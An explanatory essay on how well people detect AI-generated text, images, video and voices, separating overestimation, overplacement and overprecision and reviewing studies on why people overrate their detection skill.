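# Overconfidence in spotting AI output and how to test claims of detection skill

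## What it means to claim you can spot AI output

Generative AI systems now produce text, images, video and speech that resemble human work closely enough that people often have to judge for themselves whether a person made something. Teachers do this with student essays, editors with submissions, and viewers with short videos as they scroll. Many people believe they do it well, though few have ever taken a test.

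Researchers can check the belief. They show people items whose origin they know, collect the answers, and ask the same people how well they think they did. Studies of this kind disagree about whether people overrate themselves on average: some find that they do, and some recent ones do not. To make sense of the disagreement, it helps to separate the things that "overrate" can mean, and before that the things that "I can tell" can mean. A person who says it may have any of these in mind:

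- I am usually right.
- I am better at this than most people.
- I am sure about this particular item.
- I rarely accuse a human wrongly.

Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another. Suppose a reader judges 20 essays, 10 written by AI models and 10 by people. She flags 12 as AI, and 8 of those 12 are AI-written.

### Right answers and wrong accusations

Testing whether someone can spot AI output requires **ground truth**, the documented origin of each item. The test-taker's impression is no substitute, and neither is an author's denial of using AI. Ground truth is easy to get for AI essays, since whoever sets the test can generate them and keep a record. Human origin is harder to establish. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested people on short videos of everyday scenes. They generated the AI clips with three commercial tools. For the human-made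 clips, they took public footage from TikTok, YouTube and news sites, and checked its source attribution and whatever provenance information they could find. They also point out that online content often combines AI material with human editing. If a student drafts an essay and a chatbot polishes it, the tester must decide whether to count it as human or AI before using it in a two-way test, even when its history is fully known.

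With ground truth in hand, the reader's 20 answers sort into four groups:

| | She answered "AI" | She answered "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model wrote it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A person wrote it | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Her **hit rate**, the share of AI-generated items that she correctly calls AI, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Her **false alarm rate**, the share of human-made items that she wrongly calls AI, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Her accuracy, the share of all her answers that are right, is 14 out of 20 (8 AI items and 6 human-made ones), or 70%.

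"I am usually right" is a claim about accuracy, and a score of 70% gives it some support, since a coin flip would get about half of these essays right. A coin flip is a fair comparison because the set's **base rate**, the share of items that are AI-generated, is 50%. If AI models had written only 2 of the 20 essays, a person could have scored 90% by answering "human" every time without reading them. An accuracy figure without a base rate is therefore close to meaningless as evidence of skill. Twenty essays is also a short test, in which one more lucky guess raises the score by five percentage points.

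"I rarely accuse a human wrongly" is a claim about the false alarm rate, and the reader does badly on it because she accused four of the ten human authors. Somebody who cared only about this claim could test it on human-made items alone, but a person who never flags anything would have a false alarm rate of zero while catching no AI output. A test therefore needs the hit rate as well. Researchers use the two rates to measure separately how well a judge tells the items apart (sensitivity) and how far the judge leans towards one answer (criterion).

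The same four wrong accusations also give a second fraction, which people easily confuse with the false alarm rate. The reader flagged 12 essays, and humans had written 4 of them, so one in three of her flags was wrong. The false alarm rate instead divides those 4 by the number of human-written essays. The share of flags that are wrong would rise steeply in a pile where AI essays were rare, even if the reader judged exactly as she does now. A student facing an accusation would want to know that share for the pile their own essay came from. A reader who says she rarely accuses innocent people may mean either fraction.

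### Better than most people

The reader's rank depends on what other people score on the same essays. A score of 70% could put her near the bottom of the group if the essays were easy, or near the top if they were very hard.

Suppose she says before the test that she is better than most people at spotting AI output, and puts herself at the 80th percentile. If she then scores at the 55th percentile, ahead of 55% of the others who took the test, she is better than most people, though only just, and her estimate was 25 points too high. Without the number, her claim would have passed the test, which is a good reason to ask for one in advance.

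Testing a claim to be better than "most people" also depends on who those people are. Xue and colleagues asked participants to rank themselves among 100 American adults, then compared their answers with their actual ranks among the 973 people in the study. They used quotas to match the US population on age, gender and race, so the two groups are fairly similar. Still, adults who sign up for online studies may be somewhat better or worse at spotting AI video than adults in general, which would skew the comparison. Similarly, testing a teacher's claim to be better than most teachers requires comparing that teacher with other teachers.

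When many people claim to be better than most at spotting AI output, arithmetic alone can show that some of them are wrong. Moore and Healy note in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that a majority can be above average if the scores are lopsided, but not above the median, the score of the person in the middle. If 70 people in a room of 100 place themselves in the top half, at least 20 are mistaken, and it takes a test to find out which ones.

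### Sure about this item

In testing, **confidence** is the probability a judge gives that a particular answer is right. With two possible answers, 50% means a pure guess, 100% means certainty, and anything under 50% is a reason to switch answers. People do not always use the scale that way. Xue and colleagues let participants rate their certainty from 0% to 100%, and at least one person averaged 1% across 18 videos. Taken as a probability, that would mean expecting to get nearly every video wrong. More likely the person was reporting that they felt unsure, so test designers who want probabilities should explain what the numbers mean.

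The reason to ask for a probability is that somebody can check it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of methods for measuring people's knowledge of their own performance, observe that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside the experiment that used it. A probability of 0.7 can be compared with how often the answers given that rating were right.

Comparing a reader's confidence with her accuracy takes more than one answer. If she is 70% sure that an essay is AI and a person wrote it, that one error doesn't show bad judgement, because she allowed a 30% chance of being wrong. But if a judge gives a probability of 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the judge, as Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) point out in *Calibration of probabilities*. So the evidence for judging a claim like "I am sure about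 this one" is mostly the reader's record on earlier answers given with the same confidence.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose the essay reader said she was 95% sure of ten of her answers and 75% sure of the other ten, an average of 85%. She got eight of the first ten right and six of the second ten. Her calibration is poor because her confidence is 15 percentage points higher than her accuracy at both levels.

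Her confidence ratings are still useful because she was right more often when she felt surer. This is called **resolution**, the degree to which a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who knew her record could treat her "95% sure" as roughly 80%, though that correction would rest on only ten answers at each confidence level. A second reader who also gets 14 of the 20 right and says "70%" every time has perfect calibration but no resolution, because identical ratings don't help anyone pick out the six mistakes.

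Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a hypothetical judge who is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one, but gets only 60% right overall. The judge's confidence is much too high, yet it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. For someone deciding which accusations to pursue, this badly calibrated judge would be far more useful than the reader who always says 70%.

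A single question such as "How good are you at spotting AI, from 1 to 10?" can't show why someone misjudges their skill. Fleming and Lau point out that when a one-off self-rating is far from a person's performance, the person may be reluctant to give themselves a low mark, or may be unable to tell their good answers from their bad ones. Only confidence ratings for each answer can separate these two causes.

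### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy reviewed the research on overconfidence and found that psychologists had been using the word for three different errors. They argue that many of the contradictions in the literature come from treating the three as one.

**Overestimation** is believing your score is higher than it is. In their example, a student takes a ten-question quiz and thinks he got five right, but he got three. The essay reader predicted she would get 90% of the essays right and got 70%, so she overestimated her score by 20 percentage points.

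**Overplacement** is believing that you rank higher among other people than you do. Someone who thinks they are better than others and is right is not overplacing themselves. The essay reader claimed to be at the 80th percentile but was at the 55th, so she overplaced herself by 25 percentile points.

**Overprecision** is being more certain of individual answers than their accuracy warrants. The essay reader averaged 85% certainty and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points. Moore and Healy apply the term more widely, to excessive certainty about any belief. Researchers have often studied it by asking for a quantity such as the length of the Nile, together with a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer. (In that work "hit rate" means the share of ranges that contain the true value, which has nothing to do with catching AI output.)

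Her 25 points of overplacement and 20 points of overestimation can't be compared by size, because overplacement is measured in ranking places and overestimation in right answers.

Xue and colleagues apply the three forms of overconfidence to AI video, with an everyday sentence for each about being able to tell AI videos from real ones, being better than most people at it, and being certain about one video. These match three of the four claims behind "I can tell". The fourth, about rarely flagging human work as AI, has no separate form of overconfidence. A judge who thinks she wrongly flags one human author in ten, but actually flags four, has overestimated her accuracy on human-made items. A question about her overall score could miss this, since she might do better than she expects on the AI items.

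A person can show one form of overconfidence without another. If the essay reader had predicted 14 right answers and everything else had stayed the same, her overestimation would have been zero, but her overplacement would still have been 25 points because she misjudged everyone else's scores.

Suppose she then takes a much harder set, gets 11 of 20 right, and thinks she got 13. Because she found the essays difficult, she puts herself at the 30th percentile, but everyone else found them difficult too, and she is actually at the 55th. She has overestimated her score by 10 percentage points and underplaced herself by 25 percentiles. Moore and Healy found this same combination on hard quizzes and the reverse on easy ones. They attribute the pattern to people knowing little about their own scores and even less about other people's.

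Overprecision is harder to isolate, and the 15-point figure in the example is somewhat suspect. Averaging 85% certainty over 20 answers amounts to expecting 17 right, so the figure partly measures overestimation a second time. Moore and Healy object to the standard method for this reason. When a question has only two possible answers, being too sure about it always means overestimating your chance of getting it right. For example, a reader who was too sure that "AI" was the wrong answer would also be too sure that the essay was human, and would have answered "human". Xue and colleagues, who measured overprecision this way, acknowledge the limitation.

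One way to avoid this problem is to ask the reader about her score on the whole test. Suppose she finishes her 20 essays and says she is 95% sure she got no more than 10 right, but she got 14. She underestimated her score and was much too certain of the low figure. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses would be overprecision, even though she underestimates her own ability.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often people split in this way. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report that the three forms share a common core that is stable in a person over time, so someone who shows one form is more likely to show the others. They also note that the correlations between individual measures tend to be modest. The pattern therefore describes groups better than individuals, and a tester who wants to know whether a particular person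 overplaces herself still has to ask her for a rank and compare it with other people's scores.

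## How accurate people are, and how accurate they think they are

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, people's average accuracy at telling AI output from human work ranges from chance to about 85%. Their confidence varies much less. A group that expects to get about 60% of items right will look overconfident on a hard set and underconfident on an easy one, which explains much of the disagreement over whether people overrate themselves.

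Xue and colleagues measured accuracy and all three forms of overconfidence in the same people, using the same video clips.

### Video

The idea that people are overconfident about spotting AI video goes back to research on deepfakes, videos in which software has altered or replaced someone's face. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) found that people could not reliably detect deepfakes but overestimated their ability. Neither raising participants' awareness of the problem nor paying them for right answers made them more accurate. TheKöbis study predates tools that generate realistic video from a written prompt, so its results may not apply to current video.

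In November 2025, Xue and colleagues recruited 973 US adults and showed each one 18 silent video clips, five to nine seconds long. Half were human-made and half came from newer AI generators (OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney). Before the first clip, participants predicted how many of the 18 they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they said whether they thought it was human-made or AI-generated and how certain they were.

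Participants got 62.5% right on average, with almost no lean towards either answer (61.5% on the AI clips, 63.5% on the human-made ones). They had predicted 61.9%, an underestimate of 0.6 percentage points that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their certainty averaged 63.7%, which was 1.2 points above their accuracy but not significantly different from it. They judged their rank much less accurately, placing themselves on average at about the 63rd percentile, 12.8 points too high.

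The two near-zero averages come from large errors that cancel out. Xue and colleagues split the participants into four groups by score:

| Clips right (of 18) | People | Accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Average certainty | Actual percentile | Claimed percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 247 | 45% | 59% | 62% | 13 | 59 |
| 10–11 | 275 | 59% | 61% | 62% | 40 | 60 |
| 12–13 | 259 | 69% | 64% | 65% | 67 | 66 |
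| 14–18 | 192 | 82% | 64% | 67% | 90 | 67 |

From the bottom group to the top, accuracy rises by 37 percentage points and predicted accuracy by less than 6. Some of that mismatch would appear even if everyone knew their own skill equally well, because a score on 18 clips is partly luck and the unlucky end up in the bottom group. But luck doesn't explain all of it, because the errors people made in predicting their scores had a standard deviation of 22 points, roughly twice what chance alone would produce on a test of this length. So the lack of overestimation on average doesn't mean that people knew how good they were.

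Participants who used generative AI more were both better at the task and more overconfident, on all three measures. The link between use and overconfidence was modest, as an increase of one standard deviation in use went with an increase of 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations in overconfidence. The researchers measured use by averaging each person's answers over ten tools, so someone who always used ChatGPT and never used the other nine would score 1.4 out of 5, about the same as the average participant. The heavy users in this study are therefore mostly people who use several tools.

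Self-rated AI literacy was more strongly linked to overconfidence than use was, but I would expect that from the questions alone, because one of the three literacy items asks people whether they can tell an AI from a "real human".

Older participants scored lower than younger ones without rating themselves proportionately lower.

If the participants were better at spotting AI output than American adults in general, the 12.8-point figure is too high. It would fall to zero only if the average participant were better than 63% of American adults, which seems unlikely given the quotas.

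In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to judge whether each of four clips was real. The deepfakes had sound and showed public figures whose faces had been swapped or re-animated, or whose lips had been matched to new words. Participants judged 76% of the clips correctly, including 79% of the real ones and 72% of the deepfakes. They made more mistakes on the deepfakes but were about as confident, averaging 3.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for the real clips.

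Chen and Goh also report the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real clips, where 0 is perfect. Even perfectly calibrated people could average gaps of about this size, because each person judged only two clips of each kind. Someone who was 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time would average a gap of 0.28.

Underconfidence is common too. Xue and colleagues cite a study of AI-manipulated video by Fatima, Wu and Uzun (2026), in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% were underconfident.

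### Images

People have become worse at spotting AI images as the generators have improved. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. These are hit rates, measured only on AI images, so 54% amounts to guessing only if the same people also labelled about 54% of real photographs as AI.

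Images from newer generators aren't always harder to detect, however. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. According to PetaPixel's news report on the study, *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real* (2025), players did worst on images from generative adversarial networks, an older technique, and missed 55% of them. Some of the most difficult images were real photographs that looked unnatural.

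In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real people. The participants who made the most errors were also the most confident.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found much higher accuracy with more recent generators. They took 70 photographs from a public collection and had OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 recreate each one. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits, half of them real, in an online game. Their average accuracy was 85.2%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, later re-analysed the study's public data. They counted 1,667 people and found the same average, with almost equal accuracy on real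 portraits (85.7%) and AI ones (84.7%).

The general public would probably score lower. The players were volunteers who found the game through social media and online communities, and 78% of them were in their twenties or thirties. They also practised on four portraits with feedback before the test began.

After the last portrait, the players rated their confidence in detecting AI from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.38 between this rating and accuracy. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when people fall in the same order on both and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.) More confident players tended to score higher, with many exceptions. But we can't tell from the correlation whether the players were overconfident, because it would be just as high if every player had expected to do 10 points better than they did.

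Age explains part of the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy fell from 88.5% among players in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties, and older players also felt less confident. So unlike the older adults in the video study, these older players had at least some sense that they were doing worse. Among people playing on phones, who made up most of the sample, confidence still predicted accuracy after Kim and Kim adjusted for age, sex and exposure to AI.

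Pictures without people in them are less well studied. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were real, and the rest came from five generators. Participants got 63.7% right overall, made up of 68% of the AI images and 59% of the real ones. After each image they rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

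| Generator | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% | 65 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% | 67 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% | 69 |
| Playground v2 | 83% | 71 |
| Kolors | 87% | 71 |

Högemann and colleagues report that confidence was below accuracy for every generator except FLUX.1-dev. This is weaker evidence of underconfidence than it sounds. Across all the AI images, average confidence (68.7) and average accuracy (68.2%) were nearly the same, because confidence exceeded accuracy by a large margin for FLUX.1-dev, which offset the shortfalls for the other four. The confidence scale also ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", so a person who answers 10 may mean only that they are guessing, and guesses are right about half the time.

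Participants scored low on the FLUX.1-dev images, and the surer they were about them, the more often they were wrong. There were only five such images, so a different five might have given a different result.

This study also gives some support to the link between AI use and overconfidence. The 14 participants who never used AI tools were slightly less accurate than the others (59% against about 64%) but had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. That group is too small for a firm conclusion, and the researchers found no clear effect of AI use on accuracy.

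### Voices

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers wrote openings for four scam phone calls, including pauses and "um"s, and produced each with AI voices from Play.ht and with recordings of two American men. Twenty-two US adults listened to 16 clips and classified 37.5% of them correctly.

Bhatti and colleagues describe this as reliably worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. A listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and flipped a coin otherwise would score 37.5% on average. The study's estimate of sensitivity is better evidence. It was close to zero, meaning that listeners essentially could not tell the voices apart.

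For each of the 16 clips, listeners most often said they were "somewhat" or "very" confident in their answer. Nearly three quarters thought an AI clip of a calm voice talking about bank fraud was human, and the most common confidence rating for that clip was "very confident". Many listeners treated hesitations as a sign of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the AI scripts. The nine or so listeners who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes did little better than the rest, averaging 9.6 mistakes or non-answers out of 16.

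These results come from 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human speakers, so they may reflect the particular voices as much as people's ability. Larger studies are more encouraging. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, includes three on voices, with 294, 50 and 36 listeners. Ramos calculated that accuracy was above chance in all three. In the smallest, by Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026), Korean listeners were right 75.4% of the time. Barrington and colleagues (2025), who ran the largest, still concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify AI voice clones. Both findings can be true, because accuracy can be above chance and still too low for someone deciding whether to trust a caller.

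### Text, and how teachers do

The evidence that people perform near chance looks strongest for text. Ramos extracted 24 accuracy estimates for text, and only two were clearly above 50%. In one of those two, from Szabó and colleagues (2026), 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a story was written by a human or AI 66% of the time.

However, Ramos's method may make chance performance look more common than it is. Its margins of error depend on the number of people in a study, not on how many texts each person judged. By this method, 20 people who averaged 70% would count as indistinguishable from chance, even if each had judged 100 texts. Many of the text studies had about 20 people or fewer. The larger studies are safer to rely on, and some of them do suggest chance performance. In one, 151 consumers judged 53.2% of restaurant reviews correctly, and in another, 565 people did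 no better than chance at telling whether social media accounts were bots.

Studies of teachers are mostly small, and their results are poor:

- Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on excerpts of academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which means they wrongly flagged 36% of the human texts.
- Šindlerová and colleagues (2026) gave 60 trainee teachers essays in the style of 17-year-old students. Their accuracy was 49.9%.
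- Cardia and colleagues (2025) asked seven university instructors to tell machine-written questions about video lectures from students' questions. They were close to chance.
- Alkhofi (2025) found that 20 instructors of English as a second language had a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation into Arabic.

The last figure is a hit rate, so it could reflect a strong tendency to answer "human" as much as an inability to tell the difference. The lecturers' result matters most for anyone thinking of accusing a student, because although the lecturers did better than chance, they would have accused more than a third of the honest writers in the test.

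Ramos collected data on accuracy but not confidence, so the review can't show whether teachers are overconfident. There is some evidence on readers in general. Milička and colleagues (2025) found that people who received no feedback made most of their errors when they felt most confident. Results for specialists vary widely. Twenty surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field only 54% of the time, while Russell and colleagues (2025) found a few frequent users of AI writing tools who were almost always right.

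Ramos's table doesn't list the models that wrote the texts. The review dates from April 2026, so its studies can't include text from models released since then. If the trend for images also holds for text, people would do worse on text from today's models, but that is a guess.

### Why the results disagree

Ramos found that people did best on voices, then on images, then on text. That ranking is tentative because it includes only three voice studies, and accuracy varies at least as much within a single medium as between media. For example, players in the portrait game got 85% right, while 166 US adults in a study by Sarno and colleagues (2026) did worse than chance at identifying AI faces.

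Accuracy depends more on which items people see than on the medium. In the study of landscapes and interiors, differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in right and wrong answers, and differences between people for less than 1%. FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell come from the same developer, yet participants caught 29% of the images from one and 74% from the other. In the portrait game, players caught 89% of Imagen 3's portraits and 80% of ChatGPT-4o's. Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models, and 15 of the models also did worse on ChatGPT-4o's, so those portraits themselves seem to be harder to detect.

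Researchers also select items before showing them to participants. Xue and colleagues discarded clips that looked artificial overall, for instance because of unnatural textures. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues in which participants were much more accurate with unselected AI images than with ones the researchers had chosen from the same prompts. Which set makes the better test depends on the situation, because a person trying to deceive others will pick the most convincing image, while much of what people scroll past has not been selected this way.

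Instructions can also affect accuracy. In a study by Kober and colleagues (2026), people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The study had only 21 participants, but it suggests that accuracy in most tests, where people are told to look for AI, may not carry over to everyday life, where they usually aren't.

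Studies of confidence disagree for a further reason, which is that they asked different questions:

| Study | Confidence question | What the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Predicted score and rank before the test; certainty from 0% to 100% after each clip | Overestimation, overplacement and, less cleanly, overprecision |
| Kim and Kim | One rating from 1 to 5 after the last portrait | Whether surer people score higher |
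| Högemann and colleagues | Rating from 0 to 100 after each image | Whether surer answers are more often right; calibration only roughly |
| Chen and Goh | Rating from 1 to 5 after each clip | Whether people feel less sure where they make more mistakes |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Verbal rating after each clip | Whether people feel sure when they are wrong |

The portrait study's correlation of 0.38 and the video study's overplacement of 12.8 points are compatible, because people can have some idea of who is better at a task even if most of them place themselves too high.

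Whether people appear overconfident also depends on how difficult the items are. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted they would score 62% before they had seen any clips, so they would have made the same prediction for any set. If the researchers had chosen harder clips, on which people scored 54%, they would have reported 8 points of overestimation. With clips as easy as the portraits, they would have reported 23 points of underestimation. Their finding of no average overestimation holds for the clips they used, but can't be assumed to hold for others.

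### Which form of overconfidence has the best support

Overplacement has the best support as an average tendency, mainly because the difficulty of the clips can't explain it in the same way. Participants ranked themselves before the test, and the average percentile within a group is always about 50, however hard the test is. Their average claim of 63 would therefore have been too high with any set of clips, provided the sample was typical of the country. Xue and colleagues also cite a similar result from Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2026), who found that people overplaced themselves at spotting cancer misinformation even though they underestimated their ability to do it.

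The timing of the question may still have contributed to the result. Moore and Healy found that people tend to underestimate their rank on hard quizzes, so participants might have claimed a lower rank if asked after struggling through 18 clips.

Overprecision is easy to find on particular items, such as the FLUX.1-dev images and the scam calls. But some of that is arithmetic, because a sensible confidence rating never falls below 50%, so people must be too sure on average about any set of items they get right 29% of the time. Picking out such items after the test shows that people can be confidently wrong, but not that they are too confident in general. Xue and colleagues could check this across the whole set of videos, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by about one percentage point.

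The evidence is mixed on whether people overestimate their ability to spot AI output. Köbis and colleagues found in 2021 that people did so with deepfakes. Xue and colleagues found no overestimation on average with newer clips, although the lowest scorers overestimated themselves by 14 points.

The evidence for overplacement still comes mainly from one study of short, silent videos. Its 12.8-point figure may not apply to images or voices, because Kim and Kim, Högemann and colleagues, and Bhatti and colleagues did not ask people to rank themselves. There is even less evidence for judging a teacher's claim to be better than other teachers at spotting AI essays.

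## Why people overrate their skill at a new task

People who have never been tested on spotting AI output judge their skill by what they remember from ordinary reading and scrolling, and those memories can make almost anyone seem skilled. However, Xue and colleagues found in a study of short videos that not everyone overrates their accuracy.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Outside a test, people seldom learn where an item came from. Suppose a woman scrolls past 100 AI-generated clips in a month and recognises 30 of them. She takes the other 70 for ordinary footage and never learns that she was wrong. The only AI clips she can recall are the 30 she recognised, so she seems to have caught every one, even though her hit rate was 30%.

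She sometimes learns whether a clip was AI-generated, but she is more likely to check one she already suspects. Suppose she confirms 10 of her 30 catches, and friends tell her about 2 of the 70 she missed. Her record on the clips she knows the answer to is 10 out of 12, or 83%.

She rarely learns about her false alarms either. If she also watched 900 human-made clips and mistook 5% of them for AI, she made 45 false accusations. Few of the people who filmed those clips will hear about the accusation, let alone send her the original file, so she remembers 75 successes even though 45 of them were mistakes.

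Teachers who accuse students of using AI face a similar problem. A confession confirms the suspicion, but a denial doesn't refute it, because a guilty student might also deny it. A teacher who accuses ten students and gets four confessions and six denials can count four successes and no failures.

These invented figures show that an honest person could badly misjudge her own skill in this way, but we can't use them to estimate how many people do.

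The AI items that people recognise also tend to be the easy ones. Much AI content on social media is a joke that works only if viewers can see it is fake. People who see a lot of it can come to think that spotting AI output is easy, according to *So you think you can tell…*, an article on the psychology blog Mindwise. They then assume the same of content made to pass as real.

People overrate themselves even where feedback is plentiful, so missing feedback can't be the whole explanation. Tournament chess players have a public Elo rating that rises and falls with their results. In a 2025 study by Heck and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, about 3,000 players rated their own strength an average of 89 points above their official rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage should take about 63% of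 the points in a match, so this is a sizeable error. Some players may have been improving faster than their ratings, which depend on past games, but most probably weren't.

### Cues that feel like knowledge

People who can't tell AI text from human text rarely feel that they are guessing, because they notice something in the text and treat it as a reason for their answer.

Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes an early demonstration by Maurice Jakesch, Jeff Hancock and colleagues. They showed people self-descriptions of the kind found on the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru.com. Participants told human from AI text with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. They tended to rely on the same cues, attributing a text to a human if it used the first person, mentioned family, sounded informal or had correct grammar,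 but none of these cues helped them. The models that wrote the AI texts are now several generations old, so the particular cues matter less than the fact that people shared them.

Shared cues can also mislead people who compare notes, because they will find that they agree. Suppose that half of 100 profiles are AI-written, and that 30 human profiles and 30 AI profiles mention family. A reader who answers "human" when a profile mentions family and "AI" when it doesn't will be right about 30 human profiles and 20 AI ones, or half the total. Two readers who follow this rule will agree about all 100 profiles, while two people flipping coins would agree about roughly 50. Each reader could easily take the other's agreement as confirmation. For the same reason, a colleague's second opinion is weak support for an accusation if the colleague relies on the same signs.

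Some cues were once useful, but developers of image generators have worked to remove irregularities such as inconsistent lighting and unnaturally smooth skin, and a person who learned to look for these can't tell when they stop working. Mindwise suggests that confidence depends on how convincing a cue feels rather than on how much information it carries. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits some of the evidence. Listeners in the scam-call study trusted hesitations as a sign of a human speaker, although the AI voices hesitated too. In the video study, participants were slightly more confident about the AI clips than the human-made ones (65.4% against 62.0%), although they identified slightly fewer of the AI clips correctly.

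David Dunning, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thinks people are overconfident about unfamiliar questions because ordinary thinking readily produces plausible answers to them. He doesn't think ego is needed to explain it. He gave two general-knowledge examples in a talk published in Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*. Americans are about 80% sure they know the season in which the Earth is closest to the Sun, but only 15% correctly answer winter. They are about 65% sure where Africa lies in relation to the equator, but only 24% correctly say that most of it is in the Northern Hemisphere. Each question had four options, so guessing would do as well or better. Most people choose summer for the first question, presumably because summer is hot and being closer to the Sun seems to explain the heat.

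However, Dunning's examples are trick questions. Moore and Healy discuss researchers who argue that much of the overestimation in the literature comes from how psychologists choose their questions, and that it shrinks when they draw them at random from a subject people know. The examples therefore show how people can make confident mistakes, but not how often they do.

Overprecision may also come from failing to look for reasons to doubt an answer. Xue and colleagues call this "error neglect" and suggest that it applies to video, because people normally treat footage as a record of something that happened and don't question a clip that looks right. Participants whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy did lean slightly towards answering "human". This is only weak support for the idea, because an increase of one standard deviation in overprecision went with a shift of only about a tenth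 of a standard deviation in the criterion.

### What a little experience does

Confidence can rise after an experience that teaches a person almost nothing. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* describes an experiment in which people became more confident that they could land a plane in an emergency after watching a three-minute video of a pilot landing one. A short clip about spotting AI images could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

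The best-known work on beginners is *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), for which Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning ran six studies. In four of them, participants learned a task with several imperfect clues, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. The diseases were fictitious, so everyone started as a novice. As Dunning explains in a newspaper essay, *Skeptics say, 'Do your own research.' It's not that simple* (2022), participants decided whether each patient was healthy or sick and found out after every case whether they were right. The symptoms were informative but never conclusive, so nobody had good reason to be certain.

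Participants began cautiously and were not overconfident. After a few cases, their confidence quickly rose well above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". They attribute it to the error-filled theories that people tend to form from their first few cases. Further cases then contradicted those theories. Confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, then began to climb again.

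A beginner can easily arrive at a bad theory by chance. A novice at spotting AI essays might have ten cues in mind, all worthless, such as the use of dashes or a cheerful last paragraph. Each cue has a one-in-two chance of pointing the right way on any essay, so it has a one-in-sixteen chance of being right about the first four. If the cues are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 48% after four essays and about one in 100,000 after 20. A beginner who gets feedback will therefore drop most worthless cues before long, but someone who never learns the answers could keep one indefinitely.

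The diagnosis task differs most from everyday detection in how much feedback people get. Sanchez and Dunning's participants got an answer after every case, and the bubble of overconfidence still appeared. People who browse social media get few answers, so they may never reach the later stage, in which experience corrects their early theories. But the first few successes that inflate confidence may also come more slowly. The diagnosis studies alone can't settle whether either of these happens.

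The remaining two studies looked at financial knowledge across adult life. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, then stayed level until late adulthood, when they began to rise again. Actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout. This resembles the laboratory pattern, but these studies compared people of different ages, who differ in many ways besides experience.

Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, tested a similar idea with real illnesses. Their 86 participants, students at an American women's college, diagnosed hypothetical patients by choosing among four illnesses as new symptoms came in over three stages. One group had no preparation. Another studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and the rest could consult the sheet throughout. In a second experiment, the students could ask for more symptoms or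 stop. The table averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the three stages:

| Preparation | Excess confidence, first experiment | Excess confidence, second experiment | Asked for more symptoms (first and second chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | 19 points | 60%, 45% |
| Five minutes with the sheet | 33 points | 31 points | 42%, 33% |
| Sheet available throughout | 6 points | 12 points | 60%, 61% |

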